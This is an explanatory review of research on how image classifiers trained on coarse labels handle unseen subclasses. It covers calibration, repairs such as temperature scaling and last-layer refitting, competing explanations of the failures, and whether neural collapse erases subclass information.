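### Is this just what happens when accuracy falls?

Networks are often overconfident on any unfamiliar images, and low accuracy alone might explain the poor calibration on unseen subclasses. To test this, Su and colleagues damaged photographs of trained subclasses in 15 ways, including blur, fog and digital noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subclasses, then compared how much its confidence fell in the two cases.

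Damage lowered confidence by an average of 17.3 points across four datasets, compared with 9.9 for unseen subclasses. The difference was widest on Living-17 (19.0 against 8.9) and narrower on Non-living-26 (23.1 against 16.2). The comparison is less reliable on iNat-25, where only three kinds of damage could match the small loss of accuracy.

Su and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks react to visible damage but are blind to new subclasses. That overstates the result, because confidence on new subclasses did fall by 9.9 points. The networks were also overconfident on damaged images, where accuracy fell by roughly 28 points on average but confidence fell by only 17.3. The experiment does show that new subclasses are a worse problem for the networks than damaged images, probably because a sharp picture of a gorilla differs from the training images only in its subclass.

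### Three attempts at a repair

The simplest fix is to lower the network's confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number $T$ before applying the softmax function. With scores of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", setting $T = 2$ lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.73 without changing the answer.

Su and colleagues chose $T$ using fresh images of trained subclasses, as a developer would have to. On trained subclasses, temperature scaling lowered ResNet-50's ECE to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. On unseen subclasses, the ECE fell from 21.7 to 17.8 on ImageNet-25 and from 27.6 to 19.6 on Living-17. The best result was on iNat-25, where it fell from 19.3 to 8.3, still about six times the figure for trained species. Vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts the labels separately, did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subclasses in three of the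 four datasets.

A larger $T$ would have fixed most of the problem. When Su and colleagues chose $T$ using labelled images of the unseen subclasses, it rose from 1.2–1.7 to 2–3, and the ECE on those subclasses fell to between 2 and 5 points. But developers don't have labelled images of subclasses that are missing from their data. The larger $T$ also made the network underconfident on trained subclasses, where the ECE rose to about 10 points. A developer would therefore need to identify the images of new subclasses and apply the larger $T$ only to those.

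Su and colleagues tried three standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first was the network's confidence. The second, the energy score, combined the network's scores for all the labels. The third, Mahalanobis distance, measured how far an image's features lay from the average features of the nearest trained class. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, to measure how well each score separated images of unseen subclasses from images of trained ones.

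The first two scores reached 0.70 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tests, and 0.56 on iNat-25. With a threshold that flags 5% of images of trained subclasses, confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of images of unseen ones, and only 6% on iNat-25. Distance in the features was slightly worse than guessing, at 0.45 to 0.47. Su and colleagues attribute this to class collapse, in which a network trained on coarse labels loses the differences between subclasses in its features.

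The third repair was to start from better features. Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, froze its features and fitted a last layer for the 25 coarse labels, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done. The results on ImageNet-25 were as follows:

| Measure | Trained from random weights | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on unseen subclasses (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
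| Drop in confidence (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Novelty detection by distance in the features | 0.453 | 0.747 |

Pretraining hardly helped the network recognise new subclasses, but it matched the network's confidence better to its accuracy and made new subclasses much easier to detect. With pretraining, confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on new subclasses and by 0.56 on damaged images, so the contrast between the two almost disappeared. This limits how widely the main finding applies, because developers very often start from pretrained features. It also shows that distance-based detection failed without pretraining because of the features, not the detection method.

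The pretrained network had learned from 1,000 narrow classes, so its finer labels may have made the difference. Another experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that finer labels alone are not enough. On CIFAR-100 and the BREEDS tests, they trained networks from random weights to predict the subclasses in the training data, then froze the features and fitted a last layer for the coarse labels. The accuracy gap hardly changed for most networks, and the calibration gap changed by less than six points. But those networks learned at most 60 subclasses, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from training on many more.

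The newer designs didn't solve the problem either. ViT-B/16 had the largest calibration gap of the five on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and ConvNeXt-T had the largest on Non-living-26 by a small margin. ViT-B/16 also did poorly on trained subclasses, scoring 63.2% on Non-living-26 compared with ResNet-50's 84.0%. Because it trained badly on a dataset of this size, its results are little evidence of how it would perform after large-scale pretraining, which Su and colleagues didn't test.

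### More subclasses in training

The averages hide large differences between labels. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50's accuracy on "dog" was 98.7% for breeds in the training data and 96.0% for unseen breeds, while its accuracy on "big cat" dropped from 96.0% for trained subclasses to 5.3% for unseen ones. The training data had 117 subclasses of dog and three of big cat.

Across the 25 labels, the more subclasses a label had in training, the less overconfident the network tended to be on its unseen subclasses, with a rank correlation of −0.82 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). After accounting for the number of subclasses, accuracy on a label's trained subclasses didn't help predict the overconfidence. A developer who tested only on trained subclasses would therefore have had no warning that the network was overconfident on unseen big cats.

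The number of trained subclasses is still only a rough guide to accuracy on any single label. "Vegetable" had 11 trained subclasses and "cat" had five, but accuracy on unseen subclasses was 49.7% for vegetables and 67.0% for cats. A correlation also can't show that training on more varied subclasses causes higher accuracy. Dogs might look more alike than vegetables do, and there may have been more photographs of dogs than of the other classes.

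Su and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version, training ResNet-50 on one, two, three or four subclasses per label. They kept the number of images per label fixed, so more subclasses meant fewer images per subclass.

| Trained subclasses per label | Accuracy on trained subclasses (%) | Accuracy on unseen subclasses (%) | ECE on unseen subclasses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
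| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 25.8 |

Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose by almost 20 points without any extra images. This is the best evidence in the study that variety itself helps, and it supports that reading of Entity-13. The small gap on iNat-25 is also consistent with this, since its labels had an average of about 137 trained species each. But extrapolating from four subclasses to 137 is risky, especially since the fourth subclass added only 1.4 points.

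Training on more subclasses seems to have improved calibration only by raising accuracy, not by making the network less confident on unseen subclasses. In Su and colleagues' main results, ECE was close to average confidence minus accuracy. If that was also true here, average confidence on unseen subclasses rose from about 59% with one trained subclass to about 72% with four.

### Choices built into the score

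Scores on these benchmarks depend on how people chose to group subclasses under labels. The BREEDS software lets the user choose the depth of the labels, the number of subclasses, the part of the hierarchy they come from and how to split them. Living-17 has separate labels for dogs, wolves and foxes, whereas Entity-30 has a single label for carnivores. A model that mistakes a wolf for a dog would therefore be marked wrong on Living-17 but not on Entity-30.

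Some of the groupings are also debatable, so when a network fails to extend a label to a new subclass, the label may be partly responsible. Entity-13 puts boats and aircraft together under "craft", even though Santurkar and colleagues set out to group things by appearance. Boats and aircraft mainly share a function, which photographs don't show very clearly, so a network that learned "craft" mostly from boats could fail on an airliner without having missed an obvious visual similarity. Living-17 follows WordNet in counting the coyote as a wolf, though biologists treat it as a separate species.

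The benchmarks also count every error alike. On Living-17, calling a chimpanzee a monkey lowers a network's score as much as calling it a butterfly. Su and colleagues mention earlier research on grading mistakes by how far apart the labels are in a hierarchy, but accuracy and ECE don't account for these distances. This makes their most striking result, 5.3% accuracy on unseen big cats, hard to interpret. The network labelled about 16 of 300 photographs correctly, and the paper doesn't report which labels the rest received. "Cat" was another of the 25 labels, and if most of the rest were labelled "cat", the network had recognised much more than its score suggests.

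Grading mistakes by distance wouldn't fully solve this, because how bad a mistake is depends on how the system uses the label. Suppose a safari park's camera sounds an alarm whenever it detects a big cat outside the enclosure. Labelling an escaped leopard "cat" is as bad as labelling it "vegetable", since neither label sets off the alarm. For someone sorting holiday photographs, labelling a leopard "cat" would hardly matter.

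## Four explanations of why a coarse label fails on a new subclass

The benchmarks measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on new subclasses, but not the cause. Researchers have four main explanations. The first is coverage, where the training data contained too few kinds of dog. The second is missing features, where the network doesn't compute the numbers it would need to recognise a new kind. The third is wrong weighting, where the network computes those numbers but its last layer relies on a shortcut instead. The fourth is underdetermination, where several rules fit the training data equally well but give different labels to the new kind.

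The cause matters because some repairs take much more work than others. Refitting the last layer can take minutes, but it doesn't help if the network hasn't learned the features it needs. The developer then has to retrain the whole network, perhaps after taking new photographs.

### A hairless dog

Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from birds. Every dog in the training set has fur and four legs, and every bird has neither. One of the network's features, $f$, is +1 for an animal with fur and −1 for one without. Another, $l$, is +1 for four legs and −1 otherwise. The last layer computes the score $s = af + bl$, and the network outputs "dog" if $s$ is positive. Now suppose the network is given a photograph of a hairless dog, for which $f = −1$ and $l = +1$.

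| Rule | Weight on fur, $a$ | Weight on legs, $b$ | Score for a training dog | Score for a training bird | Score for the hairless dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fur | 3 | 1 | +4 | −4 | −2 |
| Mostly legs | 1 | 3 | +4 | −4 | +2 |

With the score for "bird" fixed at 0, both rules give every training image a probability of 0.98 on the correct label, so both have the same cross-entropy penalty, about 0.02. But the fur rule gives the hairless dog a 0.12 probability of being a dog, while the leg rule gives it 0.88. Testing on more birds and furry dogs would not distinguish the two rules.

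More training on the same images wouldn't help either. Since $f$ and $l$ are equal on every training image, each step of ordinary training changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If $a$ started well above $b$, the network classifies the hairless dog as a bird.

On the coverage explanation, the training set needed a hairless dog. A single labelled photograph of one would add a penalty of 2.13 under the fur rule but only 0.13 under the leg rule. On the missing-features explanation, the network never learned to compute $l$, because fur was enough. The last layer then receives the same input for a hairless dog as for a bird, whatever the value of $a$. On the wrong-weighting explanation, the network does compute $l$, but $b$ is too small. On the underdetermination explanation, nothing in the training data shows that either pair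 of weights was a mistake.

### Coverage

The case for coverage is that some subclasses are so rare that a training set can miss them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations with a long tail of rare ones, so a dataset contains some only once and misses others. If a subclass makes up $1/n$ of the population, a random sample of $n$ images misses it with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37% for large $n$, and contains it exactly once with about the same probability. Rare subclasses are common enough together that a classifier loses substantial accuracy by ignoring them. A network can memorise the only example of a subclass, but it has no example to memorise when the sample missed the subclass.

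*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that removing a subpopulation from training can greatly lower accuracy on the test examples that depend on it while leaving unrelated ones unaffected. If that is typical, a label extends about as far as the variety of its training examples. Santurkar and colleagues framed BREEDS as a test of whether networks can generalise beyond the limited diversity of their training data.

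The best evidence for the coverage explanation is the controlled experiment by Su and colleagues, in which training on more subclasses per label, without adding images, raised accuracy on unseen subclasses. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks that learn a new image task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. These networks improved more when classes were added to their earlier training than when images were added to each class, although results were erratic when there were too few images overall.

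Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, found no such benefit. They pretrained networks on different sets of images, fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on photographs from new cameras. With 60,000 pretraining images, using four times as many classes gave the same robustness as using four times as many images per class. Taking each label's images from more subclasses also had no effect on robustness.

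This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. Only the pretraining images varied. Every network was then trained on the same wildlife photographs and tested on photographs from new cameras, not on new kinds of animal. Ramanujan and colleagues also measured effective robustness, which is how far a network's score on new cameras exceeds the score expected from its results on familiar cameras. A change that raised both scores in the usual proportion would not count as a gain.

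A more serious weakness is that the coverage explanation needs a measure of similarity. A network trained on poodles and terriers may recognise a Dalmatian but miss a hairless dog, though neither was in the training data. To call the Dalmatian "closer" to the training dogs, we have to specify which features we are comparing, and the other explanations are partly about which features the network has.

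### Missing features

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give the strongest argument that training leaves out features that a new subclass would need. They measure a set of features $\Phi$ by the lowest average loss that any last layer can reach with it on data from a distribution $P$:

$$C_P^*(\Phi) = \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(w^\top \Phi(x),\, y)\bigr].$$

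A new feature adds information only if it reduces the uncertainty about the label that the existing features leave. For a network that already detects fur, detecting legs adds nothing on the training data, since fur separates all the dogs from all the birds. It adds a lot once hairless dogs appear. But training lowers the loss only on the data it has, so it provides no incentive to keep the leg feature. Weight decay, a commonly used small penalty on large weights, tends to remove features that seem redundant on that data.

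Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 94.9% with weight decay and 91.4% without. They then froze the features and fitted a new last layer for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The network trained with weight decay reached 29.2%, and the one trained without it reached 49.7%. Weight decay had improved accuracy on the original task but removed many of the features the new task needed. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and moved to CIFAR-10, the gap between training with and without weight decay was only three points, perhaps because telling 100 classes apart already requires most of the features that the ten classes need.

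They also trained ten ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, and joined their features. On ImageNet, the joined features scored 78.4%, compared with 75.6% for one network. On a set of wildlife photographs, again with a new last layer, they scored 49.7%, compared with 37.9% for one network. A single network with more weights than all ten combined reached only 38.7% on the wildlife photographs, so size doesn't explain this gain. Each run must have found useful features that the others lacked.

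However, these tests require a network to name the subclass, which takes finer features than assigning the right coarse label. Its features could be too poor to identify a "Mexican hairless" and still good enough to label it "dog".

An experiment in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that broad distinctions survive training better than fine ones. Its training images paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car, truck, dog or cat, and the digit always matched the class. Refitting the last layer on data without that match raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% baseline. But the network could still tell vehicles from animals with high accuracy, so training had kept most of the difference between a dog and a truck while losing some of the difference between a dog and a cat. Class collapse would be a more severe loss of fine distinctions.

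*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that if ordinary training learns a useful feature poorly, later training aimed at robustness can hardly learn it.

### Wrong weighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that the network has often already learned the features it needs. They made a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as much as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). So the network had learned good features for telling the birds apart, but the background outweighed them.

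That network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which has many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues' second experiment used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify in its bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the label in training, networks scored 0% on the worst group, where the two halves indicated different labels. A new last layer, fitted to the frozen features using images where the digit did not predict the label, reached high accuracy on the clothes, but not when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck. They conclude that the harder features are recoverable if the shortcut sometimes fails in training, or if it isn't far simpler than those features.

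An unseen subclass can easily fall outside those conditions. In the hairless-dog case, fur is a perfectly reliable cue for "dog" in training, and texture may be much simpler to detect than the number of legs. The Waterbirds test, by contrast, used familiar kinds of birds, and only their backgrounds were unusual.

Training can favour a shortcut in every run. Suppose legs are harder to detect than fur, so that $l$ is only +0.5 or −0.5 while $f$ is still +1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, $b$ grows half as fast as $a$. The hairless dog's score is then always $-a + 0.5 \times 0.5a = -0.75a$, which is negative, so the network classifies it as a bird.

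Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested whether the features or the last layer cause failures on a new domain, meaning a different source or style of image. They trained a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze its features, and refitted the last layer using data that included labelled images from the new domain. They call this "cheating" because a developer wouldn't have those images. Accuracy was 10 to 15% better than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same images, though about five points lower on a few domains. Pretrained features that hadn't been trained on the task did worse, so a large set of features alone doesn't explain the result.

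For new subclasses, the evidence is more mixed. Santurkar and colleagues found that refitting the last layer recovered only part of the accuracy lost on BREEDS, and that networks trained entirely on the new subclasses did better. Both the last layer and the features therefore seem to have contributed to the loss. Adversarial training produced features that gave higher accuracy after refitting, and on Living-17 their accuracy on the new subclasses came close to the network's original accuracy on the old ones.

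Three papers offer some evidence about how refitting works. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that refitting reduces reliance on the part of the network that carries the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), refitting set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of skin-lesion images. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), though, the gain in worst-group accuracy comes mainly from a better balance of groups in the data used for refitting. The same paper adds that no substantial theory yet explains why networks learn both the shortcut and the proper features.

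So a successful refit shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training could have found them from the original data. To move the toy network from the fur rule to the leg rule, someone must add a labeled example of an animal with four legs and no fur, or one with fur and two legs.

### Underdetermination

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They separate this from structural failure, where relying on a shortcut improves accuracy on such data. An example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that uses the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so a classifier that ignored it would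 score worse in testing. When the procedure is underspecified, a predictor that ignores the shortcut can score just as well, but nothing in training favours it.

One of their examples has the same form as the hairless dog example. In a simple model of an epidemic, the early growth in infections depends on the transmission rate $\beta$ and the length of infection $D$ only through $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference, just as the training animals determine only the sum $a + b$. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit the early data equally well, but their predictions for the peak number of infections can differ by orders of magnitude.

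If the training data don't determine which rule a model learns, arbitrary choices such as the random seed should affect its behaviour on new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but on heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten versions of a detector for diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

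Their genetic example is closer to an unseen subclass. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure by making different choices among nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All performed similarly on British people, who made up the training data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. A predictor's rank in the British test was barely correlated with its rank in the test on people from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

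Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the idea into a training method, DivDis. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both classify the training data perfectly. DivDis trains a network with two or more final layers (heads). It trains each head to predict the training labels, and pushes the heads' predictions on a batch of unlabelled new images towards statistical independence. A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree, such as a cow in a desert, and the system keeps the head that classifies those images most accurately.

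On a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird in training, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. An ensemble of two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. With four labels from the new data, DivDis also beat last-layer retraining with 128. DivDis did much worse on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an existing method tuned on the worst group.

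In the ensemble experiment, two independent runs both failed to learn a rule based on the birds, even though the data allowed one, presumably because the background was easier to learn. Underdetermination can therefore produce the same failure in every run, so comparing random seeds is a less reliable way to distinguish it from wrong weighting.

DivDis needs unlabelled photographs of the new kind, so it can't prepare a network for a breed nobody has photographed. It also needs a person who knows the right answer. Most people can easily identify a hairless dog as a dog, but a moderator may have no settled view on whether a new kind of joke is "abusive". Some AI safety researchers study the general problem of extending a concept beyond its training examples, which they call concept extrapolation.

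### Where the explanations overlap

Coverage and underdetermination often describe the same failure. Because the training set lacks hairless dogs, it can't rule out the fur rule. The two explanations differ when the added variety is irrelevant. Adding a hundred more furry breeds would widen coverage considerably, but the data would still fit both rules.

Coverage also overlaps with missing features, since a network may never learn a feature that only a very rare subclass needs. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) proves a version of this for a simplified network, in which ordinary training can't learn extremely rare features in a polynomial number of steps. Missing features are also connected with underdetermination. The networks that Zhang and Bottou joined were trained from different seeds, and each learned a different set of features that was about equally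 good for the original task.

Missing features and wrong weighting are closer to mutually exclusive explanations, at least for a particular network and new subclass, because either some last layer can separate hairless dogs from birds using the frozen features, or none can. Across many subclasses, each explanation can account for a different share of the failures, as the BREEDS result suggests.

### Results that would count against each explanation

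The coverage explanation would be doubtful if accuracy on unseen subclasses did not improve as the training set became more varied. It would also be incomplete if relabeling the same images closed much of the accuracy gap.

If a network with a refitted last layer performs as well as one trained entirely on the new subclasses, missing features do not explain the original failure. Rosenfeld and colleagues came close to this result for new domains. A large gap after refitting, like the one in BREEDS, is evidence that wrong weighting is not the whole explanation.

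It would count against underdetermination if networks gave the same wrong answer on a new subclass even when a method such as DivDis pushed them to disagree. Similar average scores across ordinary runs wouldn't be enough, because networks with similar scores can still disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues had nearly identical accuracy, but any two gave different answers on about 51% of the images, compared with about 25% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet was inevitable, since average accuracy was only 26% and each image has many possible wrong labels.

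The table shows what each explanation implies for accuracy on unseen subclasses.

| Change | Coverage | Missing features | Wrong weighting | Underdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the last layer on labelled images of the new subclasses | Gain, because the new images fill the gap | Little gain | Nearly full recovery | Large gain from a few well-chosen labels, if the features are there |
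| Train on more subclasses with the same number of images | Large gain, especially on subclasses similar to the added ones | Gain only if the added subclasses require new features | Gain only if the added subclasses lack the shortcut | Gain only if the added subclasses rule out a wrong rule; runs then agree more |
| Start from broad pretraining | Gain if the pretraining images include similar subclasses | Large gain | Little gain if the last layer still learns from the old data | A different rule may win, but runs can still disagree |
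| Use finer labels on the same images | No change | Gain, because the network must keep differences between subclasses | Gain only if the shortcut doesn't predict the finer labels | Gain only if the finer labels rule out a wrong rule |

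## Do networks trained on coarse labels still represent the subclasses?

If missing features explain why a label fails on new subclasses, a network trained only on "dog" may have lost the differences between breeds. This would also limit how developers can use the label later. For example, if guide dogs and pets have identical features, no new last layer can treat them differently.

In experiments, networks trained on coarse labels often still represent the differences between subclasses, even though a well-known pattern called neural collapse implies that these differences should nearly vanish. They are especially likely to remain when the subclasses look very different. Nearly all of this evidence comes from subclasses whose images were in the training set but had no labels of their own.

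### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues after a network already labels every training image correctly. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) lists four parts of the pattern. The features of images with the same label gather tightly around their average. The averages for different labels move as far apart as possible, so three averages would sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The last layer's weights for each label line up with that label's average. The network in effect gives each image the label whose average is nearest to the image's features.

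The usual measure of the first part is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of labels, $\Sigma_W$ describes how features vary around their own label's average, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the averages vary around the overall mean. It is roughly the spread within labels divided by the spread between them, and it falls towards zero as training goes on. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as the suppression of all other information within a class.

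Training on coarse labels doesn't reward a network for keeping subclasses apart. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the penalty for fine labels into the penalty for coarse labels plus a term for confusing subclasses within a label, and coarse training leaves out the second term. Coarse training can also favour bringing subclasses together. If two dog photographs have different features and we replace both sets with their average, the average penalty on the two photographs can't rise, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the features when the last layer is fixed. If training also penalises large features, the total penalty falls. This holds whether the photographs show two poodles or a poodle and a Dalmatian.

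But this assumes, as most proofs of neural collapse do, that training can set each image's features freely. A real network has to compute features from pixels, using the same weights for every image, so what the images look like may still affect their features.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They merged its ten classes into five labels by pairing airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these labels until well after it had stopped making errors on the training images. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ fell towards zero and the label averages became evenly spaced, so neural collapse had occurred.

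They also measured the average squared distance between the features of each pair of original classes. Early in training, the images grouped by original class, and the merged groups formed only later. At the end of training, dogs were still closer to other dogs than to airplanes, and this difference remained after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

To test how much information remained, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They compressed each image's features to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together, and used k-means to split each merged label's images into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe (a new last layer) on the original frozen features to predict the ten clusters. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the probe was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.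 If the features had fully collapsed, the probe could only have guessed between the two classes in each pair, and would have scored about 50%.

The method required knowing that each label contained two classes. Yang and colleagues also tried every way of matching clusters to class names and reported the best result, but that can't explain a score so far above 50%.

Features can collapse and still contain the subclasses. Suppose dogs and airplanes share a label, and one feature is about 10.01 for dogs, 9.99 for airplanes, and about −10 for images with another label. The variance within the shared label is then about a millionth of the variance between labels, so $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is almost zero. But if the feature varies much less than 0.01 within each subclass, a cut-off at 10 separates dogs from airplanes perfectly. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ measures how small the differences within a label are, and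 a probe can still use small differences if they are consistent.

Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class in two to make 20 labels. The features first formed ten groups and later moved towards 20, but traces of the original ten remained at the end. So the images' appearance affected the features even when the labels separated similar images.

They also proved that subclasses stay separate in a simple network trained on four clusters of artificial data, with two clusters under each label. The proof has little direct bearing on photographs because it assumes that the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, so the two subclasses under a label have nothing in common. It also assumes that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. In one example Yang and colleagues give, $n = d^{0.32}$, where $n$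 is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Taken literally, 1,000 examples would require inputs of over two billion numbers each.

The CIFAR-10 result held for random pairings and for another network design, DenseNet, though its strength depended on the training settings. It failed for an older design, VGG, where the merged classes overlapped even early in training, and Yang and colleagues don't know why.

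### Subclasses that look alike

Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network may need different features to recognise each, even when they share a label. Most real coarse labels cover things that look more alike. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 standard coarse labels of CIFAR-100, which group related subclasses.

This time the features separated only some of the subclasses. Under one vehicle label, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other three invertebrates under their label were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues grouped the same 100 subclasses at random, the features separated them much better. In an experiment on artificial data, subclasses also stayed apart only if they were different enough to begin with.

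The evidence for the standard labels is a pair of plots with no accuracy figure, so it's unclear how much information the network lost. But the 93% result clearly doesn't hold for labels in general. A network that mixes up bicycles and motorcycles would probably be even worse at telling apart two similar breeds of terrier.

Researchers have tested features learned from coarse labels on finer classes since at least 2016, when Huh, Agrawal and Efros grouped ImageNet's classes into 127 coarse ones. *Grafit* (2020) reused that grouping to test how well a network can distinguish fine classes after training only on coarse labels.

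*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) went further and used only 11 labels for all of ImageNet. A network trained on them was worse at distinguishing the 1,000 original classes than one trained without labels to tell individual images apart. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than either alone. It raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same original class to 51.4%, from 42.8% without labels. So coarse labels can help a network represent subclasses, as long as training also rewards it for telling individual images apart.

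### A loss that pulls subclasses together

Subclass differences are at greater risk in supervised contrastive learning, a training method that acts directly on the features. It scales every image's features to length 1, then pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, write the loss for an image $x$ as

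$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x^+ \in P} \log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^- \in N} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's features, $P$ is the set of other images with the same label, $N$ is the set of images with different labels, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The product $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ measures similarity, from −1 for opposite features to 1 for identical ones.

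Suppose $x$ is a poodle, $x^+$ is a Dalmatian, and the only other image is a cat with features opposite to the poodle's. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is 0.049 if the two dogs have a similarity of 0.5, and 0.018 if their features are identical. The network can therefore lower this loss by erasing the difference between the breeds. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is low as long as both dogs get a high score for "dog", which two different sets of features can produce.

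Chen and colleagues tested how much subclass information survives by training networks on coarse labels, freezing the features and fitting a linear probe for the fine classes. In the table, "no labels" is a method that trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. The column for full collapse shows roughly the best score possible if all images with the same coarse label had identical features, since the probe could then name only one fine class per coarse label. All scores are percentages.

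| Dataset | Coarse labels | Fine classes | Full collapse | Supervised contrastive | No labels | Supervised contrastive with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 34 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 49.6 |

Supervised contrastive training did worse than training without labels on every dataset, and by almost 26 points on CIFAR-10, where the only labels were "animal" and "vehicle". But it always scored higher than full collapse would. On MNIST, where the labels marked only whether a digit was below five, the probe still identified the exact digit 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that subclasses can't be reliably distinguished after complete collapse, but their networks evidently hadn't collapsed completely.

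### Learned early, then lost

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with the supervised contrastive loss on CIFAR-100's 20 coarse labels. Throughout training, they measured how accurately a linear probe classified test images into the 100 subclasses. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% on some subclasses, and then fell to a low level. Accuracy on the coarse labels never dropped, so a developer who tracked only that figure wouldn't have noticed the decline.

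In a comparison of losses on the same dataset, supervised contrastive training gave a subclass accuracy of 26.1%, not far above the 20% expected from full collapse. Chen and colleagues had reported 56.1% with the same labels and the same type of loss, but their training recipe was different. For example, they also used cross-entropy. Such details seem to have a large effect on how much subclass information the network retains.

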